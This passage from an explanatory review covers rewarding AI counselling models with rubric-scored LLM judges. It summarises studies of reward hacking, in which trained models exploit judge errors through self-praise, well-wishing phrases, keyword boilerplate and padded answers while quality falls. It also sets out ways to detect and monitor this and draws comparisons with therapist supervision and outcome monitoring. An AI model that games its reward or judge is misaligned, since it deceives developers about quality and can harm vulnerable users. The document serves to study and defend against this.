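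Even this penalty made a large difference. By the judge's count, the violation rate was 0.38 before training, 0.13 after training with the penalty, and 0.43 after training without it, so rewarding therapeutic skill alone did not make the model safer. The clinicians assessed the final model less favorably than the judge did. They found that it failed to address a crisis in about four of 20 sessions, compared with the two implied by the judge's count.

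A stricter rule would give a session with a serious violation no credit for skill. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, uses such a veto. A veto seems right for a missed crisis, but it depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. In sessions that clinicians had checked, TherapyGym's judge caught 21 of 26 failures to deal with a risk of harm and raised 31 false alarms. A veto would have removed the reward for those 31 sessions, and might have taught the model to bring up suicide with everyone. A developer who wants a veto would first need a more accurate judge, or a second one to confirm each alarm.

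### Rewarding a simulated client's progress

TherapyGym has no data on patient outcomes, and Huang and colleagues say that their results don't establish any benefit to real patients. Clinicians' ratings rose by 2.5 points per item, about four times the standard deviation among the trainees in Mainz. Nobody has studied the link between ratings and recovery over such a wide range of skill, so the clinical correlations can't show such a benefit either.

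Several other systems reward something that looks more like an outcome. In *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays an upset user and updates two numbers after each reply, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship. Each number has a starting point, a realistic target and a level that counts as failure. If anger starts at 75 with a target of 30, a conversation that lowers it to 50 has covered 25 of the 45 points, so it scores 0.56 for that half of the reward. A conversation that makes things worse scores below zero. Training raised the average score of Qwen3-8B, another small model, from −22.4 to 22.4, where 100 means reaching every target.

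*Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) calls part of its reward "symptom improvement", but the symptoms are distorted thoughts that one language model generates and another assesses. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) balances emotional and cognitive goals as a simulated user's needs change.

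None of these numbers is a clinical outcome, such as a PHQ-9 score reported by a patient. A simulated client's mood is another language model's assessment of the conversation, and that model may be wrong about what helps people in the same ways as the judge.

Simulated clients also tend to recover too easily. Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *When Clients Stop Following* that many go from resisting to agreeing within a few turns, whatever the counsellor does. They built a client that resists when the counsellor confirms its negative beliefs, and used it to train a counsellor called STREAMS. The reward is the client's emotional improvement plus progress through the stages of a session, minus a penalty for steps that don't fit the current stage. A second model checks the emotion scores to make them harder to exploit.

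Rewarding stages brings back the problem of rigid adherence, because a counsellor loses reward for dropping the plan when a client arrives with terrible news. Qin and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning made one version of STREAMS too rigid. They also say that experts' ratings contradicted those of an automatic judge, which had preferred general-purpose models that avoided confronting resistance. The evidence for this contradiction is thin, because the experts did not rate those models. Among the counsellors they did rate, the same version of STREAMS came first in both the experts' ratings and the judge's CTRS scores.

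Other developers reward the reply directly. *DELTA* (2026) rewards a reply more when its emotions match the client's, which is a poor goal if the client is in despair. *MIThinker* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a counsellor's private thoughts before each reply. It rewards the model for including every required part, matching thoughts that another model reconstructed from real sessions, and scoring well with a general-purpose reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences between replies. These preferences can capture qualities that are hard to put into a rubric, but using them makes it harder to tell what the model is learning to do.

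A developer can also use ratings more cautiously, to filter the examples that a model learns to imitate. In *CCD-CBT*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) generated therapy dialogues with GPT-4o, had a judge score them on six CTRS items, and set out to discard any with an average below 4. After this and a check for formatting and length, 98% remained. The filter removed very few dialogues, either because they were excellent or because the judge was lenient.

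### How well reward models recognise good counselling

In *PRMB*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 reward models and judges on CBT counselling. They collected 118 cases of six sessions each from textbooks, published examples and synthetic data. At nearly 14,000 points in these cases, they compared the original counsellor's reply with replies from language models instructed to be subtly bad. The flaws were based on 21 kinds of bad experience that therapy clients report, such as a therapist judging them or not listening. Three licensed practitioners checked 200 pairs and preferred the original reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them.

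The best reward model chose the original reply in 86% of pairs, but only 67% of the time when it had to pick the original out of five replies. A drop is inevitable when there are more chances to go wrong. A model that was right 86% of the time in each of four independent comparisons would get all four right only 56% of the time. A drop therefore does not by itself show that reward models are inconsistent, although Zhou and colleagues take such drops as a sign that they are. The 67% figure is still more relevant to training, which compares many replies at once.

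The reward models were better at detecting obvious misbehaviour by the therapist than harm that builds up. In pairwise comparisons, the three best reward models and the three best judges together averaged 86% on misbehaviour and 79% on flaws such as loss of hope or problems that get worse after therapy. This weakness matters because the second kind of flaw is closer to what an outcome measure would detect.

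Zhou and colleagues also had reward models choose the best of 16 new replies to each prompt, and scored the chosen replies by how closely their wording matched the original counsellor's reply. Models that did well on PRMB tended to choose higher-scoring replies, with a rank correlation of 0.70, slightly above the 0.63 for a general-purpose benchmark. PRMB also treats the counsellor's reply as the right answer, so the result is partly circular and is weak evidence of whether the chosen replies would help anyone.

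### What picking the best of 16 replies can gain

We can estimate how much a weak rating helps in this kind of selection. If ratings follow a bell curve, the highest of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If ratings correlate with true quality at r, each extra standard deviation of rating predicts r standard deviations of quality, so the expected gain is 1.77 × r. The table gives the gain, in standard deviations of true quality, for several correlations and numbers of replies.

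| Correlation of rating with quality | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 (competence in Webb and colleagues' review) | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 0.17 (competence in Power and colleagues' review) | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| 0.34 (competence in treating anxiety) | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.10 |
| 1.00 (perfect rating) | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

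With a correlation of 0.17, the chosen reply has about a 62% chance of being better than the model's average reply, compared with 55% at a correlation of 0.07. Improving the rating helps more than generating more replies, since raising the correlation from 0.07 to 0.17 with 16 replies gains more than going from 16 replies to 1,000 at 0.07.

A judge will probably predict outcomes less well than the clinicians it imitates. If its scores correlate at 0.56 with clinicians' ratings, those ratings correlate at 0.17 with outcomes, and the judge's errors are unrelated to outcomes, then its scores correlate with outcomes at only about 0.10. The gain from picking the best of 16 then falls from 0.30 to 0.17.

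These gains are in standard deviations of quality among the model's replies, which may differ very little. The standard deviation of patients' final PHQ-9 scores was about six points, but most of that variation comes from differences between the patients, which remain whichever reply a chatbot sends. So a gain of 0.30 does not mean an improvement of nearly two points on the questionnaire. The calculation also assumes that the 16 replies are independent and that quality rises with the rating across the whole range. If too much adherence is as bad as too little, the reply with the highest adherence score could be worse than an average one.

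The least certain assumption is that a correlation found among therapists applies to one model's replies. The correlation could be higher for the replies, because all 16 answer the same message and a cooperative user can't make one look better than another. It could also be close to zero, because therapists who score well on the CTRS may get better results by also being good at giving people hope. Sixteen replies from one model may differ in whether they set an agenda but hardly at all in how much hope they give, so choosing the one with the best agenda would not improve results.

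Training repeats the selection thousands of times and changes the model after each round, whereas selection alone leaves the model unchanged. With each round, the replies move further from those used to measure the correlation. In Baldo and colleagues' counselling model, the reward kept rising while quality on a separate benchmark eventually fell.

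## Detecting when a model raises its score without improving

The average reward nearly always goes up during training. It rises when the replies get better, but also when the model learns which phrases the judge rewards. To tell these apart, developers need a second measure of quality that isn't used in training.

### Why the link between score and quality breaks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a model optimises an imperfect reward. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of people and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the large model's preferences between pairs of replies, then optimised replies against the proxies. The proxy scores kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. The researchers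 relate this to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

When they picked the reply with the highest proxy score out of n, the gold score followed this curve:

gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the chosen replies have moved from the model's usual ones. α is how much the proxy helps at first, and β is how quickly that benefit shrinks as d grows. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β). It falls to zero at twice that distance, and beyond that the chosen replies are worse than the model's average reply. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using choices among up to 1,000 replies, then tested it on choices among up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall.

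Random error in the proxy would not cause the fall in quality. If the proxy equals true quality plus unrelated noise that follows a bell curve, a high score is partly luck, so true quality rises less than the score does, but it still rises. The earlier estimates of what a developer gains by picking the best of 16 replies assumed this kind of noise. For quality to fall, optimisation probably has to reach replies unlike those on which the proxy tracked quality reasonably well, much as word count stops being a reasonable guide to essay quality once pupils start padding their essays.

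More ratings postpone the problem, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to build the proxy and K is the amount of drift the developer allows (d squared). Once K passes about log M, further optimisation brings little and may do harm. By this rule, a developer who pays clinicians for 3,000 comparisons instead of 300 raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 18%.

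In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the usual penalty for drifting from the original model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, so someone still has to know when to stop training. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty's effect may depend on the training settings.

### Judges that give credit too easily

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues looked for the same pattern with rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on medical and science questions, using the share of rubric weight earned as the reward. For each subject, they trained the model once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, a panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the model's replies to 300 test questions. The panel's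 scores never affected the training.

To separate learning from exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues asked how much of the newly earned credit was false:

exploitation rate = Σ (w × N × J) / Σ (w × N)

The sums cover every criterion for every test question, and w is the criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous check, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject it. Otherwise, each is 0. Suppose the judge newly credits four criteria, with weights of 3, 2, 2 and 1, and the whole panel rejects only the first and last. The exploitation rate is then (3 + 1)/8, or 50%.

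| Subject and judge | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The exploitation rate covers only new credit, so a rate of 65% does not mean that two-thirds of the model's total score was false. The panel's scores for the medical model with the weak judge rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, so training did much more good than harm. The exploitation rate may have risen partly because genuine improvements ran out, leaving false credit as a larger share of new credit.

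Results were similar on HealthBench, which was scored by yet another judge. The medical model trained with the weak judge rose from 21% to 29% at step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain. Training with the strong judge brought it to 32%, where it stayed.

The judges made three kinds of mistake, illustrated here with the rubric for the lettings agent. In 36% of about 53,000 false credits, the judge accepted part of a compound requirement. It might credit "writing and rehearsing a script" when the reply mentions only writing one. In 35%, the judge treated something implied as stated. For example, it could credit an explanation of how avoidance keeps fear going when the reply only calls avoidance unhelpful. In the other 29%, it accepted something on roughly the right topic, such as breathing exercises before a call in place of starting with easier calls. The weak judge gave about seven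 times as many false credits as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. GPT-5.4 wrote the descriptions behind these categories and was also one of the judges on the panel, so it was explaining disagreements that involved its own judgments.

The panel is not ground truth either. Its members scored 80 to 81 for agreement with human experts on about 3,200 medical criteria, where 100 is perfect agreement. The strong training judge also scored 80, and the weak one scored 76. A developer comparing the two training judges only on a fixed set of replies might have thought the cheaper, weak judge nearly as good. The difference became much larger once a model had thousands of chances to find the weak judge's mistakes.

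Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They put the rubric into the model's instructions, so that it wrote replies that followed the rubric closely. Then they calculated how probable those same replies were when the model did not see the rubric:

gap = average of [log p(reply | question) − log p(reply | question, rubric)]

They averaged this over tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns the rubric. Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it would not have been useful for deciding when to stop early.

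### Rubrics that leave things out

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse reply if the rubric doesn't cover that reply's flaws. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare replies from the medical model trained with the strong judge with those from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it scored by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

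On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's replies scored 1.1 points higher for completeness, but 2.9 points lower for concision, 1.1 lower for relevance and 0.9 lower for accuracy. Their average length nearly tripled. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things a reply should contain, and only 9% was for errors and other faults it should avoid. Someone writing a rubric can list the facts that belong in an answer about anaemia, but not every way the answer could mislead. Under such a rubric, adding a paragraph may earn points and seldom loses any. Therapists who follow a manual too rigidly may make a similar mistake.

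The judges' preference for the original model when they compared replies without the rubric seems more secure than the size of their majority. Their instructions named conciseness as a dimension, told them to count false claims, and said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate reply. These criteria are reasonable, but a long-winded model does badly on them, so different instructions might have produced a smaller majority. On HealthBench questions, where the trained model's replies lengthened less, the judges preferred the original on only about 57% of the questions for which both scoring methods picked a winner.

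The stronger judge reduced even this fall in overall quality. In medicine, quality fell 2.3 points after training with the weak judge and about one point with the strong one. In science, it fell 1.7 and 0.3 points. But the exploitation rate and the gap in probabilities both take the rubric as the standard, so neither can reveal that the rubric is incomplete. For example, neither would flag a model that learned to satisfy the rubric by writing bloated answers.

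### Scoring on a changing part of the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) tried to make a rubric harder to exploit by changing which parts of it count. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded replies to questions from a different source. In medicine, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same replies climbed to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 20 points from its peak.

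Yang and colleagues' remedy is to leave out a new random share of the criteria at each training step. All 16 replies to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. Suppose two replies each beat their group by four points, one because of a single criterion worth four points and the other because of four criteria worth one point each. If half the criteria are dropped at random, the first reply leads by four points half the time and has no lead the rest of the time, while the second usually leads by one to three points. Both leads average two points, but a trick that satisfies one criterion gets a less dependable reward than a broadly better reply. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

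The stronger judge's scores for the largest model were as follows.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, average of steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, average of steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Across the three model sizes, the late scores improved by up to three points in medicine and seven in science. Dropping 60% of the criteria, tested only in medicine, did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of quality. Criteria in a rubric also tend to overlap. If three criteria measure much the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria together improved the results further.

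Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, stopping at the peak without dropout would have produced a model scoring 67.5%, ten points better than the late average with dropout. Stopping at the right time therefore helped more than dropout, though a developer could do both. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. That seems the better way to deal with omissions, because dropping criteria at random can't add a missing one.

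### Planting a flaw to see when the model finds it

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which flaws a judge has or when the model begins to exploit them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting a flaw themselves. One judge scored each reply by the rubric, and a second added 0.5 to the reward if the reply had a particular feature. The features were certain words, a fixed format, phrases of good wishes, and praise of the reply itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two sets of tasks, instruction following and health questions.

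The model exploited the planted flaw in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to exploit a flaw earlier when the feature it rewarded already tended to appear in good replies. Good wishes on health questions were about as common in good replies as in bad ones, and the model was exploiting them by step 68. Self-praise was more common in bad replies, and the model took more than 450 steps to start exploiting it on either set of tasks. This fits a simple explanation, that training that rewards good replies also reinforces whatever usually comes with them, but six runs is a small sample.

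Training with the bonus for self-praise could leave the model much worse than it was before training. The original model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. It scored 47.4 after training with the unflawed judge and 36.1 after training with the bonus.

Because Wang and colleagues knew roughly when each problem began, they could test ways of detecting it. Their detector is a language model that reads the training logs, compares early replies with late ones, and looks for a feature that has spread among high-scoring replies. On the six runs, its estimates of when the problem began were off by an average of 20 steps. Two monitors that examined the logs one step at a time each missed the problem in three of the six runs. A reply that ends by wishing the user well looks harmless on its own and becomes suspicious only when every reply does it. All six runs contained a problem, so the test couldn't measure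 how often the detector would raise a false alarm.

Judges also have such flaws when nobody has planted them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that automatically rewrote a model's instructions to improve its scores. The system ended up surrounding every explanation with boilerplate full of keywords that the judge scored highly.

The trained models in these rubric studies are small, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Size made little difference within that range. Mahmoud and colleagues saw the exploitation rate rise by about 25 points in models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. A far more capable model might exploit mistakes that the training judge and the stronger judges share. Scores from both would then rise together, and none of the comparisons described so far would reveal the exploitation.

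### Whether therapists perform for the scale

A therapist who knows the scale could also learn to please the rater. The closest clinical equivalent of training on a reward is paying therapists for good ratings. *Pay-for-performance as a cost-effective implementation strategy* (Garner, Lwin and colleagues, 2018) describes an American trial that did this in clinics treating teenagers for drug and alcohol problems. All 105 therapists learned the same treatment and received feedback on recordings of their sessions. In 14 of the 29 organisations, chosen at random, therapists could also earn $50 for each month in which a rater heard them deliver at least one procedure competently. They could earn another $200 for each patient who received at least 10 of 12 specified procedures, over at least seven sessions, in the first 14 weeks. Earlier studies had found that patients who received this much treatment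 used fewer drugs afterwards.

Therapists who were offered bonuses demonstrated competence more than twice as often as those who weren't, and 17.3% of their patients received the target amount of treatment, compared with 2.5% of the other therapists' patients. But their patients were no more likely to be in remission at the end. The Mental Elf, a website that discusses mental health research, suggested that such measures may miss some of what helps patients. It also reported the researchers' explanation that patients in both groups had done better than usual.

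A simpler explanation is that too few additional patients reached the target for the trial to detect a change in remission. Patients who reached the target had 1.91 times the odds of recovery, a difference of at most about 16 percentage points. Only 15 more patients in every 100 reached it, so even if reaching the target caused that whole difference, remission would have risen by about two points. A trial of this size could reliably detect only a difference of about eight points or more. The result therefore doesn't show that paying for the measure broke its link with recovery.

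The later analysis also does not show that reaching the target was still linked to abstinence once therapists were paid for it. Garner and colleagues report that the bonuses increased both the number of patients reaching the target and the days of abstinence by 325%. The two figures match because the researchers calculated the second from the first. They used both groups together to estimate how much more abstinent patients were if they had reached the target, then applied that estimate to the extra patients who reached it. If therapists had rushed through the last few procedures to earn $200, this calculation would not have revealed it.

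Other evidence is just as indirect. In Mainz, written feedback raised therapists' competence ratings without a detectable benefit to patients, but that trial was also too small. The vets in Bard and colleagues' study scored better with actors than with real farmers, as they might if they were performing for an assessor, but the two settings differed in other ways. So there is little evidence that therapists perform to raise their ratings, and none of these studies found patients doing worse as ratings rose. In several separate experiments with language models, though, a stronger judge's score fell while the training score rose.

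### A monitoring routine

Monitoring should begin before training, with a search for scoring mistakes that the model is likely to find. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained small models to solve mathematics problems, with a language model as the judge. They first taught the models to produce occasional worthless answers, such as a single bracket. In all 12 main runs in which a model exploited the judge, the first trick to take over was the one with the highest product of how often the model already produced it and how often the judge accepted it. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the right trick in only six runs.

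A developer of a counselling model could make the same calculation. If 2% of replies claim to have covered everything and the judge wrongly rewards 10% of those, it wrongly rewards 0.2% of all replies. If 0.5% of replies end with a list of helplines that don't exist and the judge rewards 60% of those, the figure is 0.3%, so the helplines are the more urgent problem. The problems in Lyu and colleagues' study had known answers, so the method may work less well on open-ended tasks.

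During training, the developer should keep three measurements out of the reward. The first is a score on the full rubric from a stronger judge made by another company. The second is a blind comparison with the original model's replies, made without the rubric. The third is a small sample of blind ratings by trained people, because the AI judges may make the same mistakes. The developer should also keep the test questions out of the training data.

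The stronger judge needs checking too. The developers in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* tuned a judge until it matched human labels 80% of the time on a small subset of their cases, but it matched just 52% on the full set. Developers should therefore measure a judge's agreement with people on cases they didn't use for tuning.

The developer could reasonably run the stronger judge every 20 to 25 steps, since scores in these experiments peaked at around 200 to 250 steps. If each step produces 512 replies, the developer tests 300 questions every 20 steps, and the stronger judge costs 20 times as much as the training judge, as it did for Yang and colleagues, monitoring adds nearly 60% to the cost of judging. Using 100 questions would cut this to about 20%, but the scores would be noisier. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the average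 is about 1.4 points with 300 questions and 2.5 with 100. The decline in Yang and colleagues' medical run was only about three points, so a test with 100 questions could easily have missed it. The developer could run the comparison without the rubric every 100 steps and have human raters score a sample at the start, midway and before release.

The decision to stop should depend on the direction in which the scores move. A constant gap between the two judges is not a reason to stop, because one of them may just be more lenient.

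| Training judge | Stronger judge with rubric | Comparison without rubric | Likely explanation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Favours the trained model | Real improvement | Continue |
| Rising | Level | Favours the trained model | Real gains are running out | Read recent replies and check more often |
| Rising | Falling | Either | The model exploits the judge's mistakes | Stop, go back to the best version and improve the judge |
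| Rising | Rising | Favours the original | The rubric leaves something out | Stop and revise the rubric |

A single low score can be chance, so one workable rule is to stop training when the average of the last three checks is more than two standard errors below the best earlier average of three, while the training score is still rising. The developer should save the model at every check so that they can return to an earlier version. Serious safety failures need a separate rule, since a rising average can hide them. If a counselling model starts to miss suicidal crises that it used to notice, training should stop regardless of the other scores.

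Someone should also read replies from early and late in the run side by side. This takes an hour or two, and the reader may notice, for example, that every reply now opens with the same compliment, even if no criterion covers compliments and no judge has mentioned them.

Each time a developer uses the stronger judge to choose a version, that judge becomes a little more like part of the training. Choosing the best of 30 saved versions has only a slight effect. But if the developer revises the rubric, retrains 20 times and always keeps the version the judge prefers, the final model will partly reflect the judge's mistakes. The last human ratings before release should therefore use new questions and come from raters whose earlier scores didn't affect which version was kept.

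## Adding outcome measurement to supervision

A stronger judge and a panel of trained raters can catch a model that games its score, but both still give opinions of the work. Therapists can also check their work by asking their patients every week how they are. Clinicians call this routine outcome monitoring, or progress feedback.

### How routine outcome monitoring works

Before each session, the patient spends about five minutes on a questionnaire. One of the most widely used is the OQ-45, which Lambert (2015) describes in *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System*. Its 45 questions cover symptoms, relationships and daily roles over the past week. Total scores range from 0 to 180, and higher scores mean more distress. American outpatients average about 81, and people not in treatment average about 45. A change of 14 points is too large to attribute to measurement error.

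Software then compares the score with those of similar past patients. Suppose a woman starts at 80, and most earlier patients who started there scored between 60 and 85 by the fourth session. If she scores 78, the software gives no warning, even though she has barely improved. If she scores 93, it warns the therapist that she is "not on track". Between 20% and 40% of patients trigger a warning, depending on the clinic.

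Some systems follow a warning with a second questionnaire about what might be going wrong, such as a poor relationship with the therapist or a lack of support from other people. Lambert describes a therapist whose client, a student about to marry, kept asking what he thought of wedding dresses. He thought she was doing this to avoid her fears about marriage. Then the software flagged her, and her answers to the second questionnaire pointed to problems with social support. He realised that her parents disapproved of her fiancé, and that her mother used every question about the wedding to raise doubts. He suggested a session with the parents. A rater listening to the earlier sessions might well have given him credit for his first interpretation.

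### Therapists' predictions against a statistical rule

Such warnings are useful because therapists can miss clients who are getting worse. Hannan, Lambert and colleagues (2005) tested how well therapists predict this in *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk*. As Lambert recounts, 20 trainees and 20 experienced therapists said after each session whether they expected the client to end treatment worse than at the start. They knew that this happens to about 8% of clients. Over three weeks they made predictions for 550 clients and expected only three to get worse. Forty did, but the therapists had identified only one of them, and that prediction came from a trainee.

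Lambert reports that a statistical rule based on the questionnaire identified 36 of the 40, but other accounts differ. The study's abstract gives 85% by the third session and 100% by the end of treatment. *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback* (de Wilde Brand, Clarke and Arntz, 2022) describes a test of the rule on 492 patients. Of these, 36 got worse, and the rule had predicted 86% of those cases by the third session. Lambert's 36 may be the number who got worse in that group. In every account, the rule identified more than four-fifths of the patients who got worse.

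A rule can catch nearly every client who gets worse if it also flags many who don't. If it flagged 20% of the 550 clients and caught 36 of the 40 who got worse, it would also flag 74 who did not. It would be right about 86% of clients. The therapists were right about 93% because they nearly always predicted that the client would be fine, so their predictions are almost no help to a supervisor deciding which cases to discuss this week.

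The false alarms also matter less than they seem to, because most flagged patients were in a treatment that was not helping them. In trials that Lambert summarises, about 20% of flagged patients got worse when nobody warned the therapist, so about four in five flags wrongly predicted deterioration. But only 22% of flagged patients had a good outcome.

Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2010), in *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, looked for signs that therapists notice when a client has got worse. They read therapists' notes on 70 sessions at a university counselling centre. Before each session, the client had scored at least 14 points worse than at the start of therapy, but only 15 of the notes (21%) recorded any worsening. Among 41 sessions where the score had worsened by at least 30 points since the previous session, 13 notes (32%) recorded it. Some therapists probably noticed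 and didn't write it down, since about 60% of the notes contained nothing about progress in either direction. Still, a supervisor who relied on those notes would have missed most of these clients.

### How much the feedback helps

Lambert reports that when therapists received warnings and the follow-up questionnaire, the share of flagged patients who deteriorated fell from 20.1% to 5.5%, and the share with a good outcome rose from 22.3% to 55.5%. But these figures come from his own group's trials, nearly all at one university's counselling centre, and he is a partner in the company that sells the questionnaire.

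The most comprehensive meta-analysis, *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out, treatment duration* (de Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021), combined 58 studies with 21,699 patients and found a much smaller effect. The table gives the effect on symptoms in standard deviations.

| Studies or patients | Effect of feedback |
|---|---|
| All patients | 0.15 |
| Patients not on track | 0.17 |
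| Not on track, therapist sees only the scores | 0.04 |
| Not on track, therapist also sees the expected course | 0.12 |
| Not on track, therapist also gets help in finding the problem | 0.36 |
| All patients, outcome measured with the feedback questionnaire | 0.19 |
| All patients, outcome measured with a different questionnaire | 0.08 |

An effect of 0.15 is a little under one point on the PHQ-9. Dropout was also lower with feedback (20.9% against 24.5%), but the difference in deterioration (4.6% against 5.4%) was not significant. Even an effect this small may be worth a few minutes of the patient's time.

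Scores alone did almost nothing for the patients who most needed a change. Therapists also have to use the reports they receive. De Jong and colleagues cite a Dutch trial in which only half the therapists actively used the reports, and only those therapists' patients benefited. A later review, *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024), mentions evidence that warnings can demoralise therapists who get no advice on how to respond.

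The last two rows of the table should worry an AI developer. The benefit more than halved when researchers measured it with a questionnaire the therapist had not been monitoring. Patients who fill in the same form every week, and know that their therapist reads it, may adjust their answers. Therapists may also concentrate on whatever the form asks about. The difference was only just significant, and de Jong and colleagues tested many such differences without correcting for their number, so it could be chance. If it is real, even patients' own reports become a less trustworthy measure once people start trying to improve the scores.

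### Why experience is not enough

*Does Practice Make Perfect?* (Lagerberg, Boswell and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Goldberg and colleagues (2016) that followed more than 150 therapists and 6,500 patients. On average, the therapists became slightly less effective as they gained experience. Patients who do badly often stop coming, and those who stay may hide their disappointment, so a therapist who doesn't use a questionnaire can repeat the same mistake for years without finding out.

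Practice with feedback from colleagues may not be enough either. Lagerberg and colleagues randomly assigned 37 Swedish CBT therapists to a waiting list or to an eight-week online course in deliberate practice, which means repeating a specific skill with immediate feedback. Each week the therapists on the course spent 55 minutes doing short role plays, such as responding to a client who doubts that the treatment suits them, and commenting on each other's answers. The researchers measured success by patients' ratings of the alliance, a modest predictor of outcome. The ratings fell by 0.40 standard deviations in the course group and rose by 0.49 in the waiting-list group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054).

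This is weak evidence that the course did harm. The therapists recruited their own patients, and the researchers got ratings for only about 10% of sessions before the course and 6% after it. More than half the therapists on the waiting list supplied no ratings the second time. The course also lacked an expert coach, whom advocates of deliberate practice consider essential. In a more encouraging case, a Canadian agency combined deliberate practice with outcome monitoring for seven years, and its therapists' results improved by a total of about 0.25 standard deviations. But there was no comparison group, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from the practice or the monitoring.

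### Whether to judge supervision by patients' outcomes

If client outcomes reveal what ratings miss, judging supervisors by those outcomes too seems natural. Ellis and Ladany wrote in 1997 that many people consider the effect on clients the "acid test" of supervision. Milne (2014), in *Beyond the “Acid Test”*, argues against relying on that test alone.

Milne mainly argues that supervision reaches the patient through a chain of steps. The supervisor has to know how to supervise and then do it properly, and the therapist has to learn something and use it in the next session, before the patient can benefit. If patients do no better, the outcome alone can't show which step failed, so Milne would measure every step. For example, many supervisors have no training in supervision, so a trial might find no effect because hardly any competent supervision took place.

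Milne also thinks the test is based on too narrow a view of what supervision is for. Supervision should first of all prevent harm, to therapists as well as patients, and what a therapist learns from one case may help only later patients. Researchers don't agree on which clinical outcome to use, either. He does not want to drop outcomes, though, and includes them as a late step in his framework.

The opposing worry is that researchers who measure the early steps will never measure the last one, patient outcomes. Milne quotes critics who see the attention to process as "side-stepping" the difficult question. Their complaint has some merit, because therapists' competence is only weakly linked to patients' recovery. If researchers had judged the written feedback in Mainz by therapists' competence ratings alone, they would have concluded that it worked, though patients did not detectably improve.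 With only the patients' scores, they could not have told whether the feedback had failed to change the therapists or had changed them in ways that didn't help. Researchers therefore need outcomes to decide whether supervision works, and the earlier measures to decide what to fix.

An AI developer depends on a similar chain of steps. Training has to change the replies, the user has to act on them, and acting on them has to help. If users of a new version do no better, the developer should check whether the replies changed at all before concluding that the idea behind the training was wrong.

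### Approval now and benefit later

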